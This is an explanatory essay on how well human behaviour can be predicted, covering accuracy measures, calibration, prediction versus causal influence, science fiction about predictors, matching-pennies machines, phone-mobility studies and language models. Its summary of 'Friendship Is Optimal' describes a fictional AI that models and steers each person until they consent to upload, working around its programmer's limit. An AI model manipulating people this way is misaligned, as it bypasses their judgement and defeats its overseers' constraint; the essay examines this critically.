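# Predicting human behaviour: how far it can go, what limits it, and what it means for manipulation by AI

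## What does it mean to predict a person's behaviour?

Predicting human behaviour means stating in advance what a person or group will do. Insurers, lenders, pollsters and advertisers do it for a living, and judges do it when they decide whether to release someone before trial. In a recent method, researchers give a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) data about one real person and ask it to answer questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. Those who study the dangers of AI worry that a machine with a good enough model of people could manipulate them, which means influencing them by deception or by bypassing their judgement instead of by informing them.

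Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) say in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that the question of how predictable people are has "no single answer", because behaviour ranges from highly regular to wildly unpredictable. The question is also difficult because "predicting people" covers several different tasks.

### What there is to predict

The least ambitious kind of prediction is about someone's next choice, such as which film she picks tonight or where she will be in an hour. Such choices recur often, so a predictor can learn from hundreds of earlier ones, and its predictions can be checked quickly. Many of these choices are habitual. Hofman and colleagues give the example "Jane will be at her usual spot today", which requires no insight into Jane. A predictor's hit rate should therefore be compared with the hit rate from assuming that people will do what they usually do.

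A person's answer to a new question is harder to predict because there is no record of her answering it, so the prediction has to rely on other information about her. But most people answer many questions the same way, which makes those answers easier to predict. A measure of accuracy therefore has to show whether the prediction captures differences between people or only the typical answer.

Life outcomes, such as whether a child will finish school or what she will earn at thirty, are often predicted years ahead. Each of these outcomes happens only once per person, so a forecaster can't learn from the same person's earlier results, and a lot can happen between the prediction and the outcome. Often a forecaster can honestly offer only a probability, which needs its own measure of accuracy.

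A forecast of a group average is a form of aggregate prediction, which is about a group as a whole rather than any named member. Errors about individuals partly cancel in an average. If a pollster guesses too high for half of the voters and too low by the same amount for the other half, her average is exactly right even though she was wrong about every voter. The average is off only when the errors for most people are in the same direction. Such a forecast should be judged by the gap between the predicted and real averages, but a small gap is very little evidence that the forecaster can predict individuals.

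In collective events, such as a bank run or a post that millions of people share, people react to one another, so even good predictions of each person alone may not predict the event. These events also tend to happen only once. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, warn that isolated predictions give no reliable estimate of accuracy, especially when someone selects them after the fact. An analyst who predicted one crash may also have predicted nine others that never happened. A fair test needs many comparable events and forecasts recorded beforehand.

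Even when the target is the same, one name can cover different tasks. Forecasting how far a post will spread is much easier after watching its first hour than before anyone has seen it, but Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers call both "predicting cascades". A forecast made after the first hour detects a success that is already under way and doesn't explain why the post succeeded.

### Accuracy, correlation and variance explained

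Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 5. If we predict 5 for everyone, we are off by one point for the first and fourth people, so our mean error is 2/5, or 0.4.

Some researchers convert an error into an accuracy by dividing it by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for digital twins. The range from 1 to 7 is 6, so the lazy predictor scores 1 − 0.4/6, or 93%, even though its predictions contain no information about how the five people differ from one another.

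"Accuracy" also commonly means the share of predictions that match exactly. By that definition, the lazy predictor gets three out of five, or 60%. Both figures are correct and both are called accuracy, so a reader who sees an accuracy figure for a model of people should first find out which kind it is.

Two further measures pick up what accuracy misses. Correlation across people runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether those who really gave higher answers also received higher predictions. It ignores whether the predictions were too high or too low overall. Variance explained, which statisticians write as R², compares the squared errors of a prediction with the squared errors of someone who gives everybody the true average:

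R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the prediction) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the average scores 0, and a prediction worse than the average scores below 0. The table adds two more invented predictors to the lazy one.

| | Values for the five people | Accuracy (by distance) | Exact matches | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 4, 5, 5, 6, 5 | | | | |
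| 5 for everyone | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 93% | 60% | undefined, counted as 0 | 0 |
| One point too low for everyone | 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 83% | 0% | 1.00 | −1.5 |
| Right except for the last person | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 97% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.5 |

The second predictor has the worst accuracy, even though it captures exactly how the five people differ. The third also contains a lot of information about them, yet its accuracy is less than four points above that of the lazy predictor, which contains none. When most people answer alike, accuracy barely reflects how much a predictor captures about the individual.

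The best measure depends on the use. Someone who wants to find the two most anxious people in a class needs predictions that correlate with the real answers, and an error that is the same for everyone doesn't change the ranking. Someone who has to set a dose or a price for each person needs small errors. The lazy predictor gets the group average exactly right, because the five real answers average 5, but it gets the spread completely wrong. This is why Peng and colleagues compare both the averages and the standard deviations of real and simulated groups.

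Hofman and colleagues show that a researcher using one model and one collection of Twitter posts could defensibly call her predictions "extremely accurate" or report that 60% of the variance remained unexplained, depending on which measure she used and which posts she counted.

Researchers can compute the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people, for one question at a time, or across questions, for one person at a time. Only the correlation across people shows whether a model can tell one person from another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes these as item-level and participant-profile correlation. Suppose nearly everyone answers three questions with about 6, 4 and 2. A predictor that gives 6, 4 and 2 for every person will have a high correlation across questions, but no correlation across people, because its predictions are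 the same for everyone.

Average error can also make a model look accurate when it only predicts scores near the middle of the scale, where most people are. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures errors separately for people with low, intermediate and high scores on a personality trait. A typical answer is most wrong for people at the extremes, so they are the best test of whether a model has learned anything about them as individuals.

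### Calibration

Probabilities need a different check, called calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance happen, about 30% of the events she gives a 30% chance happen, and so on for other probabilities.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. At a hypothetical college, 30 of 100 students will drop out. A forecaster who gives every student a 30% chance of leaving is perfectly calibrated but can't identify which students to help. A second forecaster gives 50 of the students a 50% chance and the other 50 a 10% chance, and 25 of the first group and 5 of the second leave. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are much more useful. They also have a better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for leaving and 0 for staying. Lower is better, and she scores 0.17 while the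 first forecaster scores 0.21.

### Baselines and ceilings

None of these numbers means much alone. A score needs a floor and a ceiling to stand between.

The floor is the baseline, the score of a simple prediction that ignores the individual. In the five-person example, picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random gives an average accuracy of about 68%, while predicting 5 for everyone gives 93%. A score of 93% is therefore much better than random guessing but no better than giving everyone the same answer. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses the most common answer in its sample as the baseline, which is hard to beat on questions where people mostly agree. Peng and colleagues add two baselines that suit language models: the same model with no information about the person, and the same model with only the person's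 demographic data, such as age, education and party. A digital twin that beats the first but only matches the second has learned what is typical of the person's group. Researchers also hope to find person-specific signal, the stable part of someone's behaviour that differs from the average person's.

To set an upper benchmark for a model's accuracy, researchers often ask people the same questions twice, some weeks apart. The answers don't fully match, because people misread a question, were never sure, or changed their minds. The retest ceiling is how well the earlier answers match the later ones.

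Some researchers then divide a model's accuracy by the retest accuracy and report the ratio as a relative accuracy. This ratio can be misleading. Suppose the five invented people answer again and now say 5, 5, 5, 6 and 4. Two of them have moved by one point, so their agreement with their earlier answers is 1 − 0.4/6, or 93%. Predicting "5 for everyone" also scores 93%, which gives it a relative accuracy of 100%. A better measure is how much of the distance from baseline to ceiling a model covers. If the baseline is 60%, the ceiling 80% and the model's accuracy 70%, the ratio is 88%, but the model has covered only half the distance.

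"Ceiling" is also a slightly loose word, at least for correlations, because a model can exceed the retest figure. Suppose that each answer consists of a stable part and a passing part (mood, a misread word), that the two are unrelated, and that each accounts for half of the variance. The two rounds of answers will then correlate at 0.5, as they do for the five people above. A model that predicted the stable part exactly would correlate with either round at the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, because the answers would contain noise but the predictions would not.

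Life outcomes and collective events can't be retested, because a person lives through her twenties only once and each election runs only once. Hofman and colleagues note that how well a perfect predictor could score on such outcomes is an open research problem. Without an answer, it is hard to know whether a poor forecast reflects a poor model or bad luck.

### What people will do, and what they would do if someone acted on them

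Everything so far concerns an observer who watches and guesses. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate this from acting with two small cases. A person who sees clouds must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and for that she needs a forecast of rain. A ruler in a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and for that he needs to know whether dances cause rain. In their notation X₀ is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, and the value of doing a little more of the action splits into two terms:

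dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (at the outcome Y) + ∂π/∂Y · ∂Y/∂X₀

The first term requires a prediction of Y, since an umbrella is useful only if it rains. The second contains ∂Y/∂X₀, how far the action changes the outcome, and estimating this requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for the rain dance, because its only purpose is to bring rain.

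The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the same distinction, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out as a ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x is observed, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone intervenes to bring x about. The two can differ widely. For example, a test of children's early skills may predict their later school marks, but training those skills will raise marks only if the skills themselves help, as *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* observes. If some other factor causes both the skills and the marks, the training won't raise marks even though the test still predicts them.

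The same holds for influence on a single person. Suppose a shop has only one coupon to send. Mara has a 90% chance of buying with or without it. Tom has a 20% chance without it and a 50% chance with it. An excellent predictor of purchases ranks Mara first, but the shop should send the coupon to Tom. This is because the treatment effect, the average change in behaviour that an intervention causes, is 30 percentage points for people like him and zero for people like her.

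The shop also cannot check its belief about how the coupon affects Tom the way it can check a forecast. It either sends him the coupon or does not, and never sees what he would have done in the other case. Researchers estimate the average effect by giving coupons to a random half of a large group and comparing the two halves, but they still have to infer the effect on any one person. Cartwright and Hardie (2017), in *Predicting What Will Happen When You Intervene*, offer social workers rules of thumb for making this kind of judgement about a single client, but say that the resulting models are never entirely reliable.

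A manipulator needs to know how its target would behave under each action it could take. A forecast of what the target will do if left alone does not show which action would work best. An AI system could therefore predict people very well and still be bad at steering them (choosing actions that move their behaviour towards a result it has chosen). It could also know what influences people on average while predicting individuals poorly.

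How accurately, then, can anyone or anything predict what people do, and would better prediction let an AI system manipulate them?

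## What do stories about predicting people assume?

Many people first meet the idea of an accurate predictor of human behaviour in a novel or on television. Writers seldom explain how such a predictor would work, but their plots depend on assumptions about whom it can predict, who knows the forecast and whether the predictor also intervenes. Research findings can support or undermine these assumptions, even though the stories are invented.

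### Psychohistory

Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories appeared in a magazine between 1942 and 1950 and soon afterwards as three books. In them, the mathematician Hari Seldon invents psychohistory, a statistical science of how huge populations behave. He calculates that the Galactic Empire will fall and that a dark age of 30,000 years will follow. He can't stop the fall, but he plans to shorten the dark age to a thousand years. He settles a colony of scientists, the Foundation, at the edge of the galaxy and sets up a hidden Second Foundation to guard the plan.

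The idea came from physical chemistry, which Asimov was studying at the time. In a 1976 discussion that Ingersoll (1987) published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov*, he explained that nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, yet the gas laws predict the pressure and volume of the whole gas very accurately. He thought a galactic empire with quintillions of people might be predictable in the same way.

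Suppose each person in a population tosses a coin to decide whether to join a revolt. The share who join will typically differ from one half by 0.5/√N, where N is the number of people. That is 5 percentage points for a hundred people, 0.05 of a point for a million, and 0.00000005 of a point for a quintillion. But the formula only holds if the tosses are independent. If people join because their neighbours did, the error may not shrink as the population grows.

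Seldon's first axiom is that the population must be very large. Asimov's empire has about a quintillion people, more than a hundred million times Earth's current population. If psychohistory needed that many people, it couldn't be used on Earth.

Seldon's second axiom, as quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory*, requires people to be unaware of the analysis so that their reactions are "truly random". He claims to predict those reactions, so the axiom makes more sense if "random" means that they don't depend on the forecast.

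Characters in the later stories add more axioms. The scholar Ebling Mis says that society must not change fundamentally and human reactions to stimuli must stay constant. Golan Trevize, in a sequel from 1986, adds that humans must be the only intelligent species in the galaxy. All of these axioms assume that the future will work like the past. The literary critic Charles Elkins complains in *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels* that the characters' speech shows no historical development, although they live thousands of years from now. This is a fault in a novel about the far future, but it is consistent with psychohistory's assumption that people stay the same.

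Even within the stories, it is hard to see how Seldon could know that they will. In *Psychohistory*, an essay on the original trilogy, Mark Rosenfelder points out that Seldon could only have tested his equations on the past, and that he had almost no data on dark ages because the Empire had already lasted 12,000 years. Rosenfelder compares him to a physicist from Jupiter who has only seen liquids and gases and must predict how solids behave.

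The plan goes wrong after about three centuries because of the Mule, a mutant who can control other people's emotions and conquers the Foundation. He breaks two conditions. Averages are stable only if no single person has much influence on them, and the Mule has a great deal. He also changes how people react to events, which must stay constant under Mis's axiom.

Asimov presents the Mule as a freak, but Rosenfelder argues that a population of a quintillion has many chances to produce someone like him. He counts Seldon as a second Mule, because one man's project decides whether the dark age lasts thirty thousand years or one thousand. Rosenfelder then imagines another psychohistorian, living a thousand years before Seldon. Her forecasts either miss the invention of psychohistory, the most important event of the age, or foresee it and stop there, because psychohistory can't predict a society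 that has psychohistorians in it.

Another of Rosenfelder's objections is weaker. Seldon gives himself a 1.7% chance of being executed and his new assistant a 77.2% chance of acquittal, which Rosenfelder thinks "makes hash" of the claim that psychohistory is only about crowds. But insurers also give individuals odds, based on records of similar people, without claiming to know who will die. The problem with 77.2% is its precision, because checking it would take hundreds of similar trials and the assistant has only one.

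Seldon also does more than forecast. According to EBSCO's plot summary, he manufactures the first crisis himself so that 100,000 encyclopedists and their families will agree to leave the capital. The Second Foundation later repairs the plan by acting directly on people, and the sequels reveal that a conspiracy of mind-controlling robots has been overseeing history. So even within the story, the plan's success is poor evidence that the equations work. Rosenfelder suggests that Seldon may have been just a clever politician who gave his followers a belief in their own destiny. That belief would make them confident and their enemies afraid, whether or not it was true.

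Two researchers who study societies with mathematics doubt that the axioms describe the real world. In *How Asimov was right and wrong about social prediction*, Seth Frey argues that the type of social process matters more than the number of people. He also thinks Asimov worried too much about secrecy. Public forecasts of COVID infections did not prevent the infections, and a forecast of a bank run can help cause one. Peter Turchin, who compares Asimov's science with his own mathematical study of history in *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*, adds that most people ignore academics' predictions. So secrecy is not always necessary, but it matters when people hear the forecast, care about it and can act on it, as the characters in the next few stories can.

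### Forecasts that their subjects can see

In Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956), three mutants called precogs foresee crimes up to two weeks ahead, and a police division called Precrime arrests people before they can commit them. A computer compares the three forecasts and accepts the two that agree most. One day the accepted forecast is that John Anderton, the head of Precrime, will murder Leopold Kaplan, a retired general he has never met.

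Anderton eventually discovers that the precogs did not make their forecasts at the same time, and that each one took the earlier ones into account:

1. In the first, he kills Kaplan to stop him from discrediting Precrime.
2. In the second, he has read the first forecast and decides not to kill.
3. In the third, he also knows that Kaplan is planning a military coup, and he kills him after all.

The first and third forecasts both end in a murder, but Anderton knows different things and acts for different reasons in each, so they only look like a majority. Each forecasts what he will do given certain information, and goes out of date when he learns more. Anderton can learn more because his job lets him see the reports, which other suspects never do. Dick's condition is therefore close to Seldon's second axiom, applied to one person.

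Anderton boasts that Precrime has cut serious crime by 99.8%. That figure measures the effect of the arrests, not the accuracy of the precogs. If they named every future criminal plus ten innocent people for each one, crime would fall just as far. Nobody could identify the innocent, because everyone the precogs name is locked up before the date of the predicted crime. The shop had the same problem with its coupon.

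*What's expected of us* (2005), a one-page story by Ted Chiang in the journal *Nature*, is about a device that predicts people's actions and is never wrong. The Predictor is a small device with a button and a green light that flashes one second before you press the button. People try to trick it, but if they decide to press without waiting for a flash, the flash still comes first, and if they wait for a flash and plan not to press, it never comes.

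The Predictor has a circuit that sends a signal back in time, so it responds to the actual button press and contains no model of its user. This is why it can show people its forecast and still be right. A machine that predicted from data about a person could not be guaranteed to be right if it showed her the forecast and she had resolved to do the opposite (a later section explains why).

The story is mainly about what the device does to people. They play with it for a few days, accept that they have no free will, and lose the motivation to act, though nobody is using the device to control them. A third of them end up in hospital because they won't feed themselves. The narrator, writing from a year in the future, urges readers to pretend that their decisions matter, but admits that his warning won't change how many succumb. Chiang offers no evidence that real people would react like this,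 and a story doesn't need any, but he raises a possible harm of prediction that doesn't involve manipulation.

In Alex Garland's television series *Devs* (2020), as in Chiang's story, a character sees a forecast of her own actions, but Garland lets her break it. Engineers build a quantum computer that calculates the past and future from physics, much as Laplace's demon would (an imagined intellect that knows the position of every particle). People who watch their own futures on its screen then do what they saw, until a woman called Lily sees herself shoot the head of the company and throws the gun away instead.

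The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), a retired civil servant in St Petersburg, despises the fashionable idea that people will act on their true interests once science shows them what those are. He imagines tables, like tables of logarithms, that list every human action in advance. He says people would ruin themselves on purpose to defy the tables and prove that they are not piano keys for the laws of nature to play.

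The narrator anticipates the reply that spite is a trait like any other, so a good table would include it. He answers that if someone tabulated spite too, people would deliberately go mad to win the argument. Whether that works depends on who can read the table. Someone who keeps a second, private forecast can easily predict a man who always defies the printed one, at least when he has only two options. With twenty options, knowing that he will avoid one of them barely helps to predict which of the others he will take. He also has to care about proving the forecast wrong. Most people who read that they will probably buy milk this week would still buy it.

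### Machines that model each person

The HBO series *Westworld* is set in a theme park full of robots, where the park's owners secretly record guests in order to copy their minds. In the second season (2018), the system that builds the copies reports that a human being is a short algorithm of 10,247 lines. This assumes that a person's behaviour follows from a small, fixed set of rules, and that enough observation will reveal them.

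Even if that were true, nobody could predict what a person will do next Tuesday from the rules alone. The rules describe how she will respond to a situation, so the predictor would also have to know which situations she will meet. This is easy in the park, because the owners control nearly everything that happens to a guest. Outside the park, what happens to her also depends on other people, such as anyone who might phone her, and even a complete model of her would not include them.

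The third season (2020) moves to the outside world, where a machine called Rehoboam forecasts the lives of whole populations and its owner uses the forecasts to decide who gets which opportunities. The machine predicts that Caleb, a former soldier, will kill himself, so nobody will invest in him or give him a good job, which makes his life more hopeless. If he did kill himself, the forecast would have helped to cause the death it predicted. The owner also has people confined or altered if the machine can't predict them, which further improves its record. The forecasts are secret until a rebel robot sends everyone their own file, and riots follow.

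*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a novella published under the pseudonym Iceman, is more directly about steering people. An AI called CelestAI runs an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Her goal is to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies", and she concludes that she can do this best by moving everyone's mind into her simulated world. Her programmer has forbidden her to move anyone without their consent, so she talks to people one at a time, learns what each of them wants or fears, and chooses what to offer, until nearly everybody has agreed.

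Iceman assumes that for almost every person there is some series of conversations and events that ends in consent, and that a good enough model will find it. This is a much stronger claim than that people are predictable, since a model might predict perfectly that a certain man will refuse every offer. The plot is also a poor test of persuasion, because people's circumstances change as CelestAI's insight grows. As people leave, the society around those who remain falls apart, and refusing leaves them worse and worse off. So the story doesn't show how much of her success comes from understanding people and how much from changing their circumstances.

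*Psychohistory*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the shared science-fiction universe Orion's Arm, says explicitly that anyone who can predict how a population will react to a stimulus can also manipulate that population. This is nearly true by definition, because a forecast of how people will react to a stimulus is already causal knowledge, the kind a shop needs to decide that it should send its coupon to Tom.

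### The conditions compared

| Work | Whom the predictor predicts | Do they see the forecast? | Does the predictor, or its owner, intervene? | What success depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundation* | Crowds, with odds for a few individuals | They know that a plan exists but not what it contains | Yes | Huge numbers, secrecy, unchanging human reactions |
| "The Minority Report" | Individuals | Normally not in time; Anderton does | Yes, by arrest | The suspect learning nothing new |
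| "What's Expected of Us" | Individuals | Yes | No | A signal from the future |
| *Devs* | Everything, including individuals | Some do | No | Fixed physical laws, until Lily breaks the forecast |
| *Notes from Underground* | Individuals | Yes | No | People not minding that they are predictable |
| *Westworld* | Individuals | No, until the leak | Yes | Short, stable rules and total surveillance |
| *Friendship Is Optimal* | Individuals | No | Yes, constantly | Some route to "yes" for nearly everyone |

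In these works, people who see a forecast and want to defy it can usually do so, or at least threaten to. The exception is Chiang's device, which relies on a signal from the future. The predictors that achieve their aims over long periods, such as Seldon and CelestAI, also intervene constantly, so readers may mistake their power for skill at prediction.

### Can a story be evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that fiction can't serve as evidence about the real world. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people answer with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treat the film as a historical case, as if its events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, though few of them believe it will come true.

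Yudkowsky's main objection is that a story has no probabilities. A forecaster can say she doesn't know, or give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill it with details, each of which makes the whole less likely. Storytellers also have to entertain people. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because that wouldn't be much fun to watch.

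He also thinks that stories mislead people before they weigh any evidence, by influencing which possibilities they consider at all. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a hypothesis. A scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might need 100 bits to become an even bet. Someone with 98 bits would put the odds at about one to four, and a handful more would make her nearly certain. So almost all of the evidence is needed to narrow countless possibilities down to one worth discussing, and anyone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

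Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was arguing about the medical condition of a fictional character.

Asimov would probably have agreed with much of this. When an interviewer asked whether he thought the laws of history were as inexorable as those of physics, he replied that he "wanted them to be for this particular story" and could easily write another in which they weren't. He had done the same with robots, writing one story in which they were a threat after dozens in which they were safe. Readers who thought he had changed his mind sent him indignant letters. Some readers took psychohistory seriously too. The Bactra Review's *Thought Contagion* mocks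 the American politician Newt Gingrich for recommending the *Foundation* books as models for thinking about civilisations, when Asimov knew that the science was impossible. Frey says that many of his colleagues privately think of themselves as early psychohistorians.

Still, stories can help researchers decide what to look for, even though they are useless as evidence. "People are predictable" is too vague to test. Asimov's claim is more precise: the behaviour of a large population is predictable if it doesn't know the forecast and its reactions stay constant. He had to specify these conditions because his plot depends on what happens when one fails. That precision also allowed Frey and Turchin to argue with him point by point. Dick's three reports make it easy to see that a forecast can depend on what its subject knows, which is true whether or not precogs exist. A plot can't show how often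 any of this happens, because the author decides how it ends.

Using stories this way does not fully answer Yudkowsky's point about which possibilities get attention. Writers prefer predictors that are almost never wrong. It would be hard to build a plot around a predictor that beats the baseline by a few percentage points, even though it can make a lender or an advertiser a lot of money.

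## How well can a model guess a person's next choice?

### Guessing machines

In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, two researchers at Bell Laboratories, each built a machine that played matching pennies against their colleagues. In each round, both players secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The machines won when the choices matched, so they had to predict what the person would choose.

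In matching pennies, a player who chooses at random with equal odds will break even on average against any opponent (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*). But people are bad at choosing randomly in their heads. They fall into habits, such as switching sides after a loss, and both machines exploited these habits.

Shannon's machine was the simpler one. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the memo in which he explained it. A person's last two rounds put her in one of eight situations: she won or lost the earlier round, then kept her side or switched, and then won or lost again. The machine has a separate record for each situation and plays like this:

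1. It identifies the situation she is in. Suppose she lost, switched and then won.
2. It checks what she did the last two times she was in that situation.
3. If she kept her side both times, it predicts that she will keep it now. If she switched both times, it predicts a switch.
4. If she did one of each, or has not been in the situation often enough, it chooses at random.
5. After the round, it adds her choice to the record.

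Hagelbarger's machine used the same eight situations, seen from the machine's side. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes its memory as a set of counters, one for each situation. A counter went up by one whenever keeping the same side would have won and down by one whenever switching would have won. It stopped at +3 and −3, so old habits didn't outweigh new ones for long. If the machine had won the last two times in a situation, it always followed the counter. If it had won only one of them, it had a 75% chance of following the counter, and if it had lost both, it chose at random. A person who worked out its strategy therefore couldn't exploit it for long.

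Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%, according to Tian and colleagues. Random guessing would win about 50%. Over so many rounds the lead is far too large to be luck, but the machine was still wrong nearly half the time. When engineers connected it to Shannon's machine, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45 with roughly half as many relays. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software and got almost the same result. They then wrote a program that searches the whole game for longer repeated patterns, and it beat both machines.

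Tian and colleagues' own program beat 27 of 30 volunteers. It models people as thinking a limited number of steps ahead. The most naive player expects her opponent to repeat his last choice, a slightly more sophisticated one expects him to have anticipated that, and so on. The program estimates how many steps ahead a person is thinking and how this changes after she wins or loses. Its 90% win rate is for whole matches, and a program can win most long matches with only a slight edge in each round. One that guesses right 53% of the time would win about 97% of matches that last 1,000 rounds.

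### Where people go next

People playing matching pennies try to be unpredictable, but in everyday life people seldom do, and much of their behaviour is routine. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) asked how well someone could predict people's movements from their past movements alone. They used three months of billing records from 50,000 frequent mobile phone users. Each time someone used their phone, the records showed the nearest tower, which located them to within an area of about three square kilometres.

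The records lacked a typical user's location for about 70% of hours. Song and colleagues therefore estimated what complete records would have shown, tested the estimate on 100 people whose location they had for every hour, and dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps.

They measured uncertainty about a person's location as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely options. If a typical user moved at random among the towers she visited, her location each hour would have about six bits of entropy, as if she were choosing among 64 places. When the calculation included how often she went to each place and in what order, the entropy fell to 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2^0.8, or 1.74, places.

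Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, turns this entropy into a limit on accuracy. If a person moves among N places with entropy S, then the share of correct predictions can't exceed the value of Π that solves

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π)

H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The other term covers wrong guesses, which make up a fraction 1 − Π of all guesses and leave N − 1 places where the person could be.

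Suppose that S is 0.8 bits and N is 50 places, so log₂(N − 1) is about 5.61. The equation has no tidy solution, but we can try values of Π:

- Π = 0.9 gives 0.47 + 0.56 = 1.03 bits, which is too much uncertainty.
- Π = 0.95 gives 0.29 + 0.28 = 0.57 bits, which is too little.
- Π = 0.925 gives 0.384 + 0.421 = 0.805 bits, which is almost exactly right.

So no predictor that knows only this person's past locations can be right more than about 92.5% of the time. Song and colleagues found a limit close to 93% for nearly everyone in their data, including people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

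This 93% is an upper limit, not the score of a working predictor, and it may be unattainable. The formula gives the highest accuracy compatible with a given entropy, and a predictor can reach it only if, whenever its guess is wrong, the person is equally likely to be at any of the other 49 places. If the uncertainty is always between two places, such as her home and her office, an entropy of 0.8 bits allows an accuracy of only 76%.

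A predictor with other information could also exceed the ceiling. The ceiling comes from the entropy of a person's own past locations, so it doesn't apply to a predictor who has read her calendar. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, describes research in which knowing the movements of a person's friends made that person's movements more predictable.

Song and colleagues also tested a simple rule that guesses, for each hour of the week, the place where the person has most often been at that hour. It was right about 70% of the time on average and about 90% at night, but did worse around lunchtime and in the early evening, when people were on the move.

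Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, object that a predictor can score well on hourly data mostly by guessing that people will stay where they are. They had GPS records from 604 people in Copenhagen, most of them students. Using steps of an hour and squares 1.7 kilometres wide, to match the earlier study, they found a ceiling of 95.5% on prediction accuracy. But guessing that each person would stay put was right 88.3% of the time. With shorter steps both numbers rise towards 100%, because hardly anyone changes place from one minute to the next, so a researcher can make people look more predictable just by shortening the step.

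Ikanovic and Mollgaard then asked where a person would go when she next left her current place. They removed the time she spent travelling and standing still, leaving only the sequence of places she visited. The ceiling on prediction accuracy fell to 71.1%. A simple rule that predicts whichever place has most often followed the current one scored 39.8%.

| Question | Simple rule | Score of the rule | Estimated ceiling |
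|---|---|---|---|
| Where is she this hour? (Song and colleagues) | Her most common place at this hour of the week | 70% | 93% |
| Where will she be in the next hour? (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | Where she is now | 88.3% | 95.5% |
| Where will she go when she leaves? (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | The place that most often followed this one | 39.8% | 71.1% |

People usually go next to a place they have been to before. A rule based only on a person's past places cannot predict a first visit to a new one. People who chose among more places were harder to predict, and extroverts were slightly harder to predict than introverts, but the distance people travelled made no difference.

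Published accuracies range from over 90% to under 40%, according to *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (2018), and these choices about what to ask help to explain the range. Simple rules sometimes do nearly as well as any rule could. Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, estimated a ceiling of 88% for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, and models that used only the last few places a person had visited reached 87% or more. These people were predictable mostly because of habit, which a model could use without any information about their reasons for going anywhere.

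### Does predicting text require a model of people?

Large language models also start out by predicting a person's next choice. Developers train them on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) that somebody wrote.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to get it. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model would have to factorise each product to predict its primes, which is much harder. The same can be true of ordinary writing. An angry customer can write a letter of complaint without analysing her anger, but a model that has seen only the first two lines will predict the rest better if it can infer what upset her and how she tends to express herself.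 Training therefore rewards a model for learning anything about writers that improves its predictions, even once it is as clever as they are.

Yudkowsky is right about what training rewards, but that doesn't tell us how accurate a model will become. Training on the list in his own example would not produce a model that can factorise very large numbers. A model can also predict most words from grammar and topic without learning much about the writer. If two customers write the same two lines and then continue differently, even a perfect predictor can only give probabilities for what comes next. And what people write about gambling, for example, may not match what they do.

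If models learn about people by predicting text, training them for another purpose might make them worse at predicting what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. The paper compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. The base model predicted the participants' responses better in almost every comparison.

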